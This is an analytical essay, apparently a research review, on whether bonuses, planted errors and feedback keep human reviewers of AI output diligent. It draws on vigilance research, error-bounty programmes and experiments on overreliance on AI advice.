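In the running example, planting errors in 50 of 1,000 outputs gives a careful check a 4.5% chance of earning the bonus, so a bonus of $2.22 is enough to cover 10 cents' worth of effort. A careful reviewer collects about 45 bonuses for planted errors, or $100 in total, whether the AI errs on 2% of the other outputs or 0.02%. No expert has to settle these 45 claims, because the errors are already known, and the reviewer's earnings depend little on luck.

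Gold questions are much less effective if the employer shows the AI's ordinary output on them. The AI is wrong on about one in 50, so a reviewer who copies it scores 98%. To make careful checking worthwhile, the employer would have to pay more than $111 for each correct gold answer, compared with $2.22 for each planted error caught.

Ordinary gold questions are still useful for catching false alarms, which the theorem doesn't cover. Yin and colleagues assume that a reviewer who finds no error accepts the output. But with yes-or-no labels, a reviewer could reverse every answer without reading anything, collect all 50 bonuses, and make nearly all the real labels wrong. The employer can stop this by including 50 gold questions that the AI answered correctly and deducting $2.22 or more for each one the reviewer reverses.

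Planted errors would also change the earlier crowding-out calculation, in which the break-even accuracy reward grew tenfold as the AI improved. With planted errors in 5% of outputs, each dollar of bonus raises the share of outputs checked carefully by 0.045, so a $4.44 bonus offsets the same fixed loss of 0.2 at either of the AI's error rates. An employer who found that such a bonus worked would have less reason to fear that it would backfire after an AI upgrade.

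Yin and colleagues used simulated reviewers, not people, to label survey and protein data. They combined planted errors with a method for choosing the items most worth labelling. The combination needed about 80% less money than the alternatives to reach the same statistical precision on the survey data, and about 70% less on the protein data. It still did better when the simulated reviewers made only a quarter to three quarters of the expected effort. But these reviewers all followed the model in how they responded to money, and had no sense of duty that a bonus could weaken.

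### Whether reviewers can recognise planted errors

If reviewers can spot a planted error at a glance, they can collect the bonus and skim everything else. Yin and colleagues argue that when reviewers recognize planted errors only some of the time, the incentive is weaker but doesn't disappear. Its strength depends on how likely a reviewer thinks it is that an ordinary-looking output contains a planted error. If the reviewer puts the chance at 4% when the true planting rate is 5%, effort in the paper's example falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The method still outperforms the alternatives in simulations that include a reduction of this size.

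The problem is much worse if reviewers immediately recognise 40 of the 50 planted errors. The other 10 are among the remaining 960 outputs, so each output has only about a 1% chance of being a planted error, and reviewers' effort on them falls to 0.1. They still catch 82% of the planted errors but only 10% of the AI's real ones. An employer who measured diligence by the share of planted errors they caught would think the reviewers were doing well.

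An employer can plant errors by altering correct AI answers, for instance by moving the box around a pedestrian. This is easy to do in bulk, but the changes may not look like the AI's own mistakes. Another option is to reuse real AI errors that earlier reviewers corrected. Yin and colleagues prefer these because they are realistic, though the supply is limited. It also leaves out the errors that every earlier reviewer missed, which are the ones the employer most needs reviewers to find. Errors from an older model may stand out once a newer model makes subtler ones.

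A planted error can be easy to correct and still serve its purpose, as long as finding it takes the same close reading as finding a real one. Yin and colleagues point out that in proofreading, most of the work is reading closely enough to find the mistake, and fixing it takes seconds.

The size of a planted error also affects whether reviewers catch it. If an error is too small, a careful reviewer may reasonably let it pass, and if it is too large, anyone will see it. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 29% of planted errors that were 2 points away from the correct rating, 41% of those 3 points away and 55% of those 4 points away. An employer could therefore make the same reviewers look careless or diligent by planting smaller or larger errors, so a comparison between bonus schemes has to use planted errors of equal difficulty.

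### Test or feedback

Airports have used planted threats to check baggage screeners for decades. Screeners examine X-ray images for weapons and explosives, which hardly ever turn up. In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger describe a system that inserts realistic fake threats during routine screening. Screeners get a message after detecting a fake threat, failing to respond to one in time, or raising an alarm when the system had inserted nothing. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues report that many airports use the technology to measure screeners' performance. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to a 1964 remark by Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

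A large part of the appeal of planting errors is that reviewers are told what they caught and missed. A reviewer of AI output who works carefully through 1,000 items with 50 planted errors would learn of 45 catches and 5 misses. Without planted errors, they would hear about a few confirmed flags and never about a miss. Cognitive evaluation theory predicts that such feedback supports intrinsic motivation. Planting also makes errors more common, which by itself helps people notice them.

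But a radiologist may resent discovering that the hospital altered an AI report to test whether reviewers were paying attention. The experiments on control suggest that testing everybody openly should do less harm. Yin and colleagues' scheme requires openness anyway, since the incentive works only if reviewers know that errors have been planted and roughly how often. Yin and colleagues also call for fair wages, transparent policies and respect for reviewers' autonomy.

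The airport screening system that Hofer and Schwaninger describe responds with messages, not money, so it cannot show how a bonus would change this balance. A payment for each planted error might make the message feel more like recognition, but it might also make a professional focus on earning $2.22 prizes. An employer could test this by planting the same errors in everyone's work, giving everyone the same feedback, and paying only half of the reviewers for the errors they catch.

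Scores from planted errors are also noisy. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors in the long run will typically catch between 41 and 49 out of 50. With only 10 planted errors, scores of 7 and 10 could easily come from equally careful people. A bonus for each catch evens out over time, but an employer who dismissed reviewers after one bad batch would lose many good ones.

### Bounties for errors in science and software

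The University of Bern's *ERROR* programme pays people to look for mistakes in published psychology research. It runs from February 2024 to January 2028 with 250,000 Swiss francs of funding. According to Dementia Researcher's *Cash for catching scientific errors*, reviewers check highly cited papers for errors in code, statistical analyses and references. The project's founders think science relies too much on luck to find such mistakes. They cite an influential economics paper by Reinhart and Rogoff, whose errors came to light because Herndon happened to try reproducing its results.

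ERROR's payment rules address several of the problems above. Reviewers receive a base rate, so they still earn something for carefully reading a sound paper. They earn more if they find errors, and the amount rises with the errors' severity. The project judges severity, which reduces the gain from exaggerating. It also pays authors who agree to the examination if their work proves reliable, which gives them a reason to cooperate. ERROR aims to estimate how common errors are and whether finding them is worth the cost. Its stated goals don't include comparing paid reviewers with unpaid ones, so it may show that a bounty can work in practice without showing how the money affects reviewers' motivation.

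Software projects have more experience with bounties, and some have recently received many false alarms. The makers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, began paying for reports of security flaws in April 2019. Over nearly seven years, they paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. In *The pressure* and earlier blog posts, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, recounts how AI-written reports overwhelmed the scheme. The share of reports that described a real flaw fell from more than 15% to less than 5% in 2025.

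Signal detection theory predicts this when false alarms carry no penalty. Writing a plausible report used to take skill and time, so being wrong meant wasted effort, but AI largely removed that deterrent. LWN, a news site about free software, reports Stenberg's complaint that every report arrives marked as critical. He tried requiring people to declare their use of AI, banning offenders and shaming them in public, but people lied on the form and opened new accounts. He decided against charging a fee for each report, partly because it would deter some people with real findings. Charging reviewers for false alarms could likewise deter honest ones who are unsure.

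curl stopped paying at the end of January 2026. Reports dropped sharply at first, though the project had also moved to a different reporting platform, which it soon abandoned. A few months later they were arriving at twice the 2025 rate, and Stenberg judged their quality higher than ever before. So the project did not need a bounty to attract good reports. It is tempting to conclude that the money had been driving out people who cared about security, but the AI tools that people use to find flaws may also have improved in the meantime. Nor can money alone explain the earlier flood, because other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, saw no comparable rise in reports.

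Google had similar trouble on a larger scale. On 1 October 2026, it stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its open-source bounty because of a surge in automated submissions that were mostly invalid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*).

An employer that pays people to review AI output is less exposed to false alarms than either project. It knows who its reviewers are, it can stop sending work to those who flag carelessly, and nobody can submit more flags than there are outputs in a batch. It can also pay for corrections instead of flags, much as Google still pays for security improvements through its Patch Rewards Program. Raising a false alarm then takes some effort again, because the reviewer has to supply a correction, except where that only means changing a yes to a no.

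## Whether pay keeps attention from lapsing

The payment schemes described so far rest on the assumption that reviewers can check as carefully as they choose to, which may not hold for a whole shift. A reviewer who misses an error in the second hour may have stopped trying, or may be trying as hard as ever but no longer noticing errors. A larger bonus could restore effort, but a reviewer who can't keep noticing errors needs a break. In either case, the miss doesn't show that pay has reduced the reviewer's intrinsic motivation.

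### How detection falls over a session

In the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They were well trained and had strong reasons to care, yet they missed more submarines the longer they were on watch. *Vigilance and Target Detection* recounts that the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Mackworth to study the problem. In Mackworth's Clock Test, people watched a pointer move in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. Their detection rate fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In later experiments it was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

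*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. A half-hour break, feedback or even a telephone call could reduce or remove the decline in performance. A telephone call gives people little rest, so if it restores their performance, they probably had some attention left that they were not using.

When people start to detect fewer signals, they may have become worse at telling signals from noise, or they may have adopted a stricter threshold, demanding stronger evidence before they report anything. In many experiments false alarms fall as well, which suggests a stricter threshold, perhaps because people have learned how rare the signals are. In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions and found that sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from noise, fell in the large majority of them,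 though most researchers had thought for years that stricter thresholds explained most of the decline. People may also stop looking for a while, and then they make neither catches nor false alarms. In the statistics this is hard to distinguish from a stricter threshold combined with lower sensitivity.

Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still treat the cause of the decline in vigilance as an open question. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* points out that the decline does not always appear. It may be milder in AI review than in the Clock Test, where signals lasted only a moment. A reviewer whose mind wanders halfway through a paragraph can reread it, unless a quota leaves no time.

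### Why people miss rare errors

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even at the start of a session. This is the low-prevalence effect. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023) describes the classic experiment, in which Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in simulated baggage scans. The tools appeared in 1%, 10% or 50% of the scans, and people missed a larger share of them when they appeared less often. Expert mammographers and newly trained airport security officers showed the same pattern in other studies.

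The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Part of that gap may come from lack of practice, since players had seldom seen the rarest items before.

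People also raise fewer false alarms when targets are rare. In a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, people saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report when one was slightly larger. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2% to 36%. Both correct detections and false alarms rose as targets became more common. According to *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), the usual interpretation is that people who expect few targets demand more evidence before reporting one and stop searching sooner.

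When errors are rare, a reviewer paid for accuracy earns more by demanding stronger evidence before flagging an output. In signal detection theory, the best threshold for flagging is a likelihood ratio of 1 when half of the outputs are wrong and 49 when 2% are wrong. Suppose a reviewer's evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for correct outputs and one for wrong ones, three standard deviations apart. With half of the outputs wrong, the reviewer should catch 93% of the errors and wrongly flag 7% of the correct outputs. At a 2% error rate, the same reviewer, reading just as closely, should catch only 58% of the errors and wrongly flag 0.3% of the correct outputs. An employer who saw the catch rate drop this way after an AI upgrade could easily blame laziness or lost motivation, although the reviewer would be doing what the pay rewards.

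Some misses have causes other than a deliberate threshold for reporting a target. Hadjipanayi and colleagues cite work by Fleck and Mitroff, who reduced misses by letting people correct their last answer, so some errors were probably hasty responses. But they also cite an experiment by Hout and colleagues in which rare targets were still harder to find even though neither slips of the finger nor ending the search early could explain the result. Having two people search together reduced misses in a laboratory mammogram task. An employer could try letting reviewers correct their last answer or work in pairs without changing anyone's pay.

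### Paying people to find rare targets

If people miss rare targets because looking for them earns little on average, a larger reward should help. Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona (2009), in *Homo economicus in visual search*, asked people to find a familiar object in a cluttered scene. They varied how often the object appeared and what people gained or lost by detecting or missing it. Detection fell as the object became rarer, and higher rewards for finding it raised detection again. A model in which people maximise their expected reward accurately predicted their behaviour at every combination of frequency and reward. The researchers suggest designing rewards to improve detection of rare targets such as cancers in medical images.

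This is good evidence that pay can change how many rare targets people report, but it doesn't show that they search more carefully. In the example above, an employer could restore the 93% catch rate by making a missed error cost the reviewer 49 times as much as a false alarm. In 1,000 outputs, the reviewer would then catch about 19 of the 20 errors instead of 12, but would also raise about 65 false alarms instead of 3. The whole change would come from a lower threshold for flagging an output, not from extra vigilance. That may still be worth paying for if a missed error is a missed cancer.

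Hadjipanayi and colleagues used a task that made this harder to do. People memorised three household objects and decided whether any of them was among the eight objects on the screen. Half of the displays contained one. In the first experiment, which offered no reward for performance, one object made up 70% of the appearances, another 20% and the last 10%. The odds of missing the rarest object were about eight times those of missing the most common one.

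In later experiments, participants earned points towards a £25 lottery prize, but only for correct answers given within one second. Correctly reporting that no target was present also earned points, so calling everything a target would have been a poor strategy, and the time limit meant people could earn little more by searching longer. When rarer objects earned more points, people found them faster and missed fewer of them than a separate group who earned the same for every object. Rarity still had a stronger effect than reward. The reward seems to have made people prioritise the rare objects, though they may also have needed less evidence to report one. Experiments by Won and Leber and by Clark and Gilchrist contradict the finding that reward can make up for rarity, so an employer should not rely on that effect.

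### Paying people to stay alert

The vigilance decrement, the decline in attention during a long task, gives a more direct test of whether people are unwilling or unable to continue. According to resource theories, attention draws on a limited supply that only rest can restore, so a reward may make people try harder but shouldn't stop the decline. According to the opportunity cost model, attention doesn't run out, but people move it to something else, such as daydreaming or planning dinner, when that seems more worthwhile than the task. If so, the right reward could keep them alert.

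Before *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* (2016), Esterman, Grosso and colleagues had found some support for resource theories. People who could earn money or a shorter session performed better overall than people offered nothing, but their performance declined just as fast. The researchers then noticed that paying for each correct response gives people less reason to keep trying as the session goes on, because half of the money is already won or lost by the halfway point.

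Their new experiments used a ten-minute task in which photographs faded into each other every 0.8 seconds. People had to press a button for city scenes, which made up 90% of the photographs, but not for mountains. Everyone in the paid versions began with $18. In one version, they lost 25 cents each time they pressed for a mountain. In the other, they lost the entire $18 if they pressed for one particular mountain, marked with a green border. This mountain could supposedly appear at any time, but it always came after the ten minutes that the researchers analysed, so the full $18 was at stake throughout that period.

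Each row of the table describes a separate group of 17 or 18 people who did the task twice. The figures are changes in their sensitivity per minute, in standard deviations.

| First session | Change per minute | Second session | Change per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cents per error | −0.08 | One $18 loss | −0.01 |
| One $18 loss | −0.11 | 25 cents per error | −0.07 |
| No money at stake | −0.11 | One $18 loss | 0.00 |
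| One $18 loss | −0.03 | One $18 loss | +0.02 |

People facing small losses performed better overall than unpaid people in the earlier study, but their performance still declined. The threat of one large loss prevented this decline in all three groups that had already done the task once. Of the two groups new to the task, one declined steeply, and the other's decline was small enough to be due to chance.

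These figures measure sensitivity, so a greater readiness to report targets cannot explain them. Practice cannot fully explain them either, because the group that moved from the $18 loss to small losses still declined in its second session. Resource theories therefore cannot fully explain the decline in attention, at least for ten minutes of a practised task. Esterman and colleagues also cite an experiment by Hopstaken and colleagues in which performance fell over two hours and recovered when the researchers then offered a reward. In *Dissociable Effects of Reward on P300 and EEG Spectra*, money improved accuracy and speed only when people's vigilance was already low.

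The timing of rewards could therefore matter more than the theory of planted errors suggests. In the model by Yin and colleagues, fifty planted errors worth $2.22 each give a reviewer who is indifferent to risk the same incentive as one planted error worth $111. The photograph experiments suggest that one large prize might keep reviewers alert for longer, provided they don't learn until the end whether they have already passed the planted error. But even a reviewer who catches 90% of errors would lose the $111 one time in ten. The experiments also involved only ten minutes of looking at photographs, so the result may not hold for an afternoon of reading reports.

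The experiments by Esterman and colleagues don't show what happens when a reward stops, because no group went from a paid session to an unpaid one. Hadjipanayi and colleagues did not withdraw rewards either. These studies show that money can improve attention while it is on offer, but without a later unpaid session for everyone, we cannot rule out that the price effect hid crowding out.

Researchers who add such a session should also compare when reviewers miss errors during it. If a bonus has weakened reviewers' sense of duty, they should be less careful from the first few outputs after it ends. Tiredness should show only later and improve after a break. These patterns may overlap, since people who care less may also get bored sooner. Offering an unexpected reward late in the session would help to show whether reviewers are unwilling or unable to catch more errors. If they immediately start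 catching more, without more false alarms, they were able to do so before the reward was offered.

### When the AI seems sure

AI output can also reduce effort by making a check look unnecessary. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky studied this with online workers who judged whether factual statements were true. In the first stage, 1,501 people assessed 30 statements each. For each statement, they saw an estimate from GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, of the probability that it was true, and they could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and greater accuracy raised their chance of earning another $20.

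Workers spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI put the chance at 50%. That is a sensible response to being paid for accuracy. If the AI is 95% sure, checking perfectly instead of simply following it can raise a worker's chance of earning the 35 cents by at most five percentage points, which is worth 1.75 cents. At 50%, a perfect check can add up to 17.5 cents.

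A second stage compared workers' effort with and without the AI's assessments.

| | Without the AI's assessment | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per statement | 48.3 seconds | 44.6 seconds |
| Used an outside source | 69% | 63% |
| Clicked the search link provided | 42% | 37% |
| Correct answers | 68.9% | 72.3% |

Agarwal and colleagues use "effort crowd-out" for the fall in effort when the AI's information replaced some of the workers' own research. Crowding out in the sense used by Deci or by Frey and Jegen is a different effect, in which pay reduces people's wish to do a task well. The experiment cannot show that effect because everyone had the same pay.

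The lower effort reduced accuracy only slightly overall. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that seeing the AI's assessment would have made workers 0.1 percentage points less likely to be right if they had relied only on the evidence they gathered themselves. The loss was 2.7 points on statements that the AI rated less than 25% likely to be true. The larger problem was that workers trusted their own evidence too much and overruled the AI when it was right. Automatically accepting the AI's confident answers and asking people only about the rest raised accuracy to 74.9%.

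Under that policy, reviewers would not catch errors the AI makes with confidence, which may be the ones an employer hires them to find. But it saves their attention for the statements where they help most. There are fewer such statements as AI improves. GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 86.4% of the statements when it could search the web, and Agarwal and colleagues calculate that the best policy for that model would send only 13.9% of the statements to people. This would beat full automation by 0.4 percentage points, compared with 2.3 points for GPT-4o on the same sample.

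Dell'Acqua's experiment, in which recruiters judged résumés with a better or a worse AI, found a much larger effect. Agarwal and colleagues report that the more precise AI reduced effort by nearly 40%, and that recruiters were more accurate overall with the less precise one. The experiment compared two qualities of AI, whereas the table compares AI help with no help. Even so, Dell'Acqua's result is the stronger warning for employers, because the loss of effort outweighed the benefit of better advice. It doesn't point to crowding out by pay either, since the experiment varied the quality of the AI.

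AI may also affect intrinsic motivation. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation*, ran four online experiments with 3,562 people. Working with generative AI improved people's performance on professional tasks, but when they then did a task alone, they reported less intrinsic motivation than people who had not used AI. This is closer to crowding out than anything in the fact-checking experiment, because motivation fell and not just effort. But the cause was working with AI, and the experiments did not compare different ways of paying people. After AI has done the interesting part of one task, people may find the next one dull however much they are paid. The participants were also using AI to produce work, not searching its output for rare mistakes.

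The finding still makes crowding out harder to measure at work. Suppose a company gives its reviewers a new AI assistant and an accuracy bonus in the same month, and they then catch fewer planted errors. Either change may have reduced their sense of duty, or the assistant may have made the remaining errors seem too rare to be worth looking for.

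## Experiments that paid people to check AI output

Several research teams have asked people to check AI answers and offered some of them a bonus. The bonuses usually changed average accuracy by a point or two, up or down, and none clearly made people less careful. This is evidence against a large, immediate loss of diligence. It is weaker evidence against a small or delayed one, because most sessions were short, the AI was often wrong, and the work generally stopped when the bonus did.

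### Bonuses that hardly changed accuracy

In the largest experiment, by Beck and colleagues, 2,784 online workers checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers wrote the AI's answers themselves so that they could control the errors. Each worker saw ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure. Everyone earned £1.95, and half learned just before starting that the most accurate 10% would get another £0.75.

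Offering £0.75 to the top 10% of workers had no meaningful effect. Workers who received the offer flagged slightly more figures, including correct ones, and were no more accurate. A one-in-ten chance of £0.75 is worth 7.5 pence, or less than a penny per table, so the price effect was probably tiny. Beck and colleagues also suggest that workers may have thought the top 10% was out of reach, or may already have been doing their best. Some wrote to the researchers to say they cared about the task. Workers were also limited by their skill. They caught 82% of spelling mistakes in the figures, such as two confused digits, but only 31% of errors that broke the reporting rules, even though the rules were on the screen.

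Requiring a little extra effort changed workers' behaviour more than the money did. Half of the workers had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure, while the others only had to click. Those who had to type rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Employers who try to discourage careless flagging by paying for corrections instead of flags would probably face the same trade-off.

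This comparison also shows that the experiment could detect small differences. Accuracy was 68% among workers who had to type and 66% among the others, a gap that would rarely arise by chance. The smallest payment in Gneezy and Rustichini's test lowered scores by about ten percentage points. If the £0.75 offer had lowered accuracy by a similar amount, the effect would have been obvious.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, offered online workers a much larger bonus for correctly judging whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. Workers who rated at least six sentences and got at least 80% of them right received a bonus equal to their hourly pay. The bonus experiments used 280 sentences on which a separate fact-checking AI had little confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time.

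Among workers without AI help, accuracy was 67.3% with no bonus and 68.9% with a bonus of an extra hour's pay, a difference that could easily be chance. Among workers who saw search results and quotations that the fact-checking AI had found, accuracy was 73.3% without the bonus and 72.4% with it. Accuracy was also slightly lower with the bonus among workers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, and that difference could be chance too. The bonus groups with AI help did the task a week later than the others, which makes those two comparisons less reliable. Still, showing workers good evidence seems to have improved accuracy more than offering the bonus did.

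The bonus had one possible benefit: workers without AI help were more accurate on the sentences that the fact-checking AI got wrong (67.1% with the bonus, 61.4% without). These sentences were harder than the others. The workers never saw the AI's verdicts, so the bonus could not have helped them resist its bad advice. The overall averages imply that accuracy on the remaining sentences fell from about 71% to 70% with the bonus. If the bonus had no effect, a gap at least as large as the one on the harder sentences would still occur by chance about one time in twenty (p = .049), and Jain and colleagues made several such comparisons.

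The bonus did not reduce overreliance on the AI. When the AI was wrong, seeing its reasoning and verdict cut workers' odds of answering correctly by just over half without a bonus and by about two-thirds with one.

The 80% threshold may have weakened the incentive. Someone who is right 67% of the time has a 36% chance of reaching 80% after six sentences, but only about a 12% chance after 25, so people had a reason to stop early. Workers with the bonus do seem to have spent longer on each sentence, so it probably increased their effort, but the extra effort produced few extra correct answers. Ho and colleagues had found the same limit when people transcribed handwriting.

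In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, before giving their final answers. The model answered three of the four questions correctly. Everyone earned £18.16, and half also learned that they could earn another £6. Knowing about the extra £6 made no significant difference to their accuracy.

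However, the £6 bonus depended on whether GPT-3.5 became at least ten percentage points more accurate on 72 similar questions when it imitated a participant's way of questioning it, not on whether the participant answered correctly. Participants had no way of knowing whether careful work would improve the model that much, and nobody earned the bonus. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of paying people for correct answers.

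A later study by the same team came closer to testing the effect of paying for accuracy. Freelancers saw GPT-4's answers to 48 similar questions and researched each one online for about 20 minutes. In the first wave, 67 people earned $17.50 per question, whatever they answered. In the second, 39 people also earned $15 for each correct answer. Half of the people in each wave received AI-written suggestions for what to look up. People without suggestions were right 74% of the time in both waves, compared with 75% for the AI. People with suggestions were right 72% of the time in the first wave and 75% in the second.

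These stakes were high for online work. Someone who raised their chance of being right from 75% to 85% would earn an extra $1.50 per question on average. But Recchia and colleagues did not assign the pay at random and changed the instructions at the same time, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Where higher stakes helped

An earlier experiment did find that higher pay reduced overreliance. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) gave 114 people difficult mazes and an AI's suggestion of the correct exit. Half the participants also saw the AI's route highlighted. Each person earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, in random order. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when earning 50 cents.

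*Raising the Stakes* (2024) describes a similar result in an experiment on spotting fake reviews. The experiment presented potential earnings as money participants could lose, and they rejected incorrect AI advice more often when more money was at stake.

Money may have worked better with mazes because anybody can check a route by tracing it, so extra effort nearly always leads to the right answer. But checking a company's emissions against reporting rules also takes knowledge. In another maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, the screen marked the AI's route in blue from the point where it went through a wall. The 15 people who saw this accepted none of the AI's wrong answers. An employer that can make errors this visible may not need to pay reviewers a bonus for catching them.

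Paying people helps less when they see no reason to doubt the AI. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment by researchers at three French and Italian universities, in which people trusted wrong answers from an AI and paying them for accuracy barely helped. With the AI's advice, their accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, while their confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The share willing to say "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3%.

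False confidence could explain why. If 76% was people's own estimate of their chance of being right, they would have expected even a perfect check to raise that chance by only 24 percentage points, when the real gain would have been 91. A reward for accuracy would then have seemed worth about a quarter of its real value. Evidence of the AI's true error rate might have helped more than a larger reward.

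### Paying people to answer without the AI

Holstein and colleagues tried a different kind of bonus, which rewarded people for reaching a correct answer on their own. It was meant to offset the overreliance in their model, where a person accepts the AI's answer when

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

Here P_AI and P_H are the chances that the AI and the person working alone are right, γ is the reward for a correct answer, β is the penalty for a wrong one, and λ is the effort of working alone. A bonus θ for each correct answer reached alone adds θ·P_H to the value of working alone, so the condition becomes

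P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ·P_H − λ)/(γ + β)

If θ equals λ/P_H, the expected bonus exactly covers the effort. The person then accepts the AI's answer only when the AI is at least as likely to be right as they are.

The person in the earlier example would be right 90% of the time working alone, values the effort at 10 cents, and earns 50 cents more for a correct answer than for a wrong one. A bonus of 11 cents removes this person's 20-point bias towards accepting the AI's answer. With a bonus of 20 cents, the AI would have to be right 106% of the time before this person would accept its answer, so the person would reject even a perfect AI. But 20 cents is the right bonus for someone who would be right only half the time. A single bonus can't suit everyone, and Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that employers can rarely observe effort or ability.

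The formula depends on the sum of γ and β, so a 10-cent penalty for a wrong answer should reduce overreliance as much as a 10-cent reward for a right one. The day-care study gives reason to doubt this, because people can also take a fine as a sign that a lapse matters little. A Clemson University trial scheduled for August to October 2026 should provide some evidence. According to its registration, *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives* (2026), participants will count objects with and without an AI's recommendation, and the researchers will study how penalties for wrong answers affect participants' reliance on it.

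Holstein and colleagues tested their bonus on 180 people in three groups of 60. Participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each one, they saw the AI's answer and its level of confidence. They could accept the answer or move to another screen and choose one of 16 categories themselves. The researchers picked photographs on which the AI was wrong about half the time. Wrong answers carried no penalty, and participants could earn at most £1.80 from their answers.

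- The baseline group earned 6 pence for each correct answer.
- The fixed-bonus group earned 3 pence for each correct answer, plus 3 pence if they had chosen it themselves.
- The targeted-bonus group also earned 3 pence for each correct answer. They got another 6 pence if they had chosen it themselves, but only on the 15 photographs where the AI had low confidence.

| | Baseline | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
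|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer directly | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to answer alone, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Photographs completed, out of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people much less likely to accept the AI's answer directly. But people could also earn the bonus by copying the AI's answer instead of accepting it. Under the fixed bonus, moving to the next screen and entering the AI's answer earned twice as much as accepting it, if the answer was correct. Some participants said they did this. Others must have worked out the same answer themselves, so the second row of the table overstates the copying.

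Even so, the first row exaggerates how much more people thought for themselves. Adding the two kinds of agreement together better shows how often people ended up with the AI's answer. That share fell by only about 7 to 9 percentage points with the fixed bonus and 14 to 16 with the targeted one, depending on whether the second row is a share of all photographs or only of those that people chose to answer alone.

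### Checking the statistics

Holstein and colleagues report that the fixed bonus significantly lowered accuracy and the targeted bonus significantly raised it, but their own figures don't support this. They give the fixed bonus's effect as d = −0.10, meaning the gap between the groups was a tenth of the typical difference between individuals. The t statistic compares a gap with what chance would produce, and significance usually requires a value of about 2. With 60 people in each group, t is approximately d × √(60/2), or 5.5 times d, so an effect of 0.10 gives a t of about 0.5, not the reported 6.0. If the bonus made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large more than half the time. The same is true of the targeted bonus, for which the reported t is 5.0.

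The likely cause is how the analysis weighted participants. It gave more weight to people whose accuracy it could estimate more precisely, which is reasonable. But under the formula in the appendix, a person who classified 25 photographs and got 64% right has a weight of about 109. If the calculation treated these weights as numbers of people, each group of 60 would have counted as about 6,500, which would produce almost exactly the reported t values.

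With the correct group size, the targeted bonus could plausibly have changed accuracy by anywhere from a loss of three percentage points to a gain of five, so the experiment can't show whether it helped or hurt slightly. The result that Holstein and colleagues consider most important is also uncertain. On the ten photographs where people usually do better than the AI, accuracy rose from 49.9% to 57.3% with the targeted bonus. That would be a valuable improvement, but chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in six.

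The fall in direct acceptance is much better supported. Its effect sizes of 1.6 and 1.3 give t values of about 9 and 7, even with 60 people per group. The exact percentages are less reliable, because the weighting counts people who almost always or almost never accepted the AI's answer most heavily. The paper also reports acceptance separately for three sets of ten photographs, and the simple averages of those rates are 48% for the baseline group, 21% for the fixed bonus and 33% for the targeted one. These averages show a smaller drop than the weighted percentages do, but it's still large.

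An employer would also care about how much work people finished. Multiplying accuracy by the number of photographs completed gives about 16.3 correct answers per person in the baseline group, 17.0 with the fixed bonus and 15.4 with the targeted bonus. People with the targeted bonus reported a higher mental workload than the baseline group, which may partly explain why they finished fewer photographs.

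### What the experiments say about crowding out

None of these experiments found a reliable drop in accuracy while the bonus was on offer. The best evidence comes from Beck and colleagues, because their experiment was large and their bonus was small. The small bonus matters because Gneezy and Rustichini's results suggest that small payments are the most likely to backfire, and because a small payment brings too little extra effort to offset a large loss of motivation.

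The bonus that Jain and colleagues offered, an hour's pay, could have been large enough to hide a loss of motivation. People might have tried harder for the money but cared less about the task, leaving accuracy about the same. Accuracy would also have stayed about the same if people lacked the skill to do better. They spent longer on each sentence, so the net effect on effort was probably positive, but that doesn't show whether motivation fell.

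The experiment by Holstein and colleagues might offer a way around this problem, because the targeted bonus applied to only half of the photographs. If the bonus had weakened people's general wish to do well, their accuracy should have fallen on the other half. But they were right 79.6% of the time on those photographs, compared with 78.6% for the baseline group.

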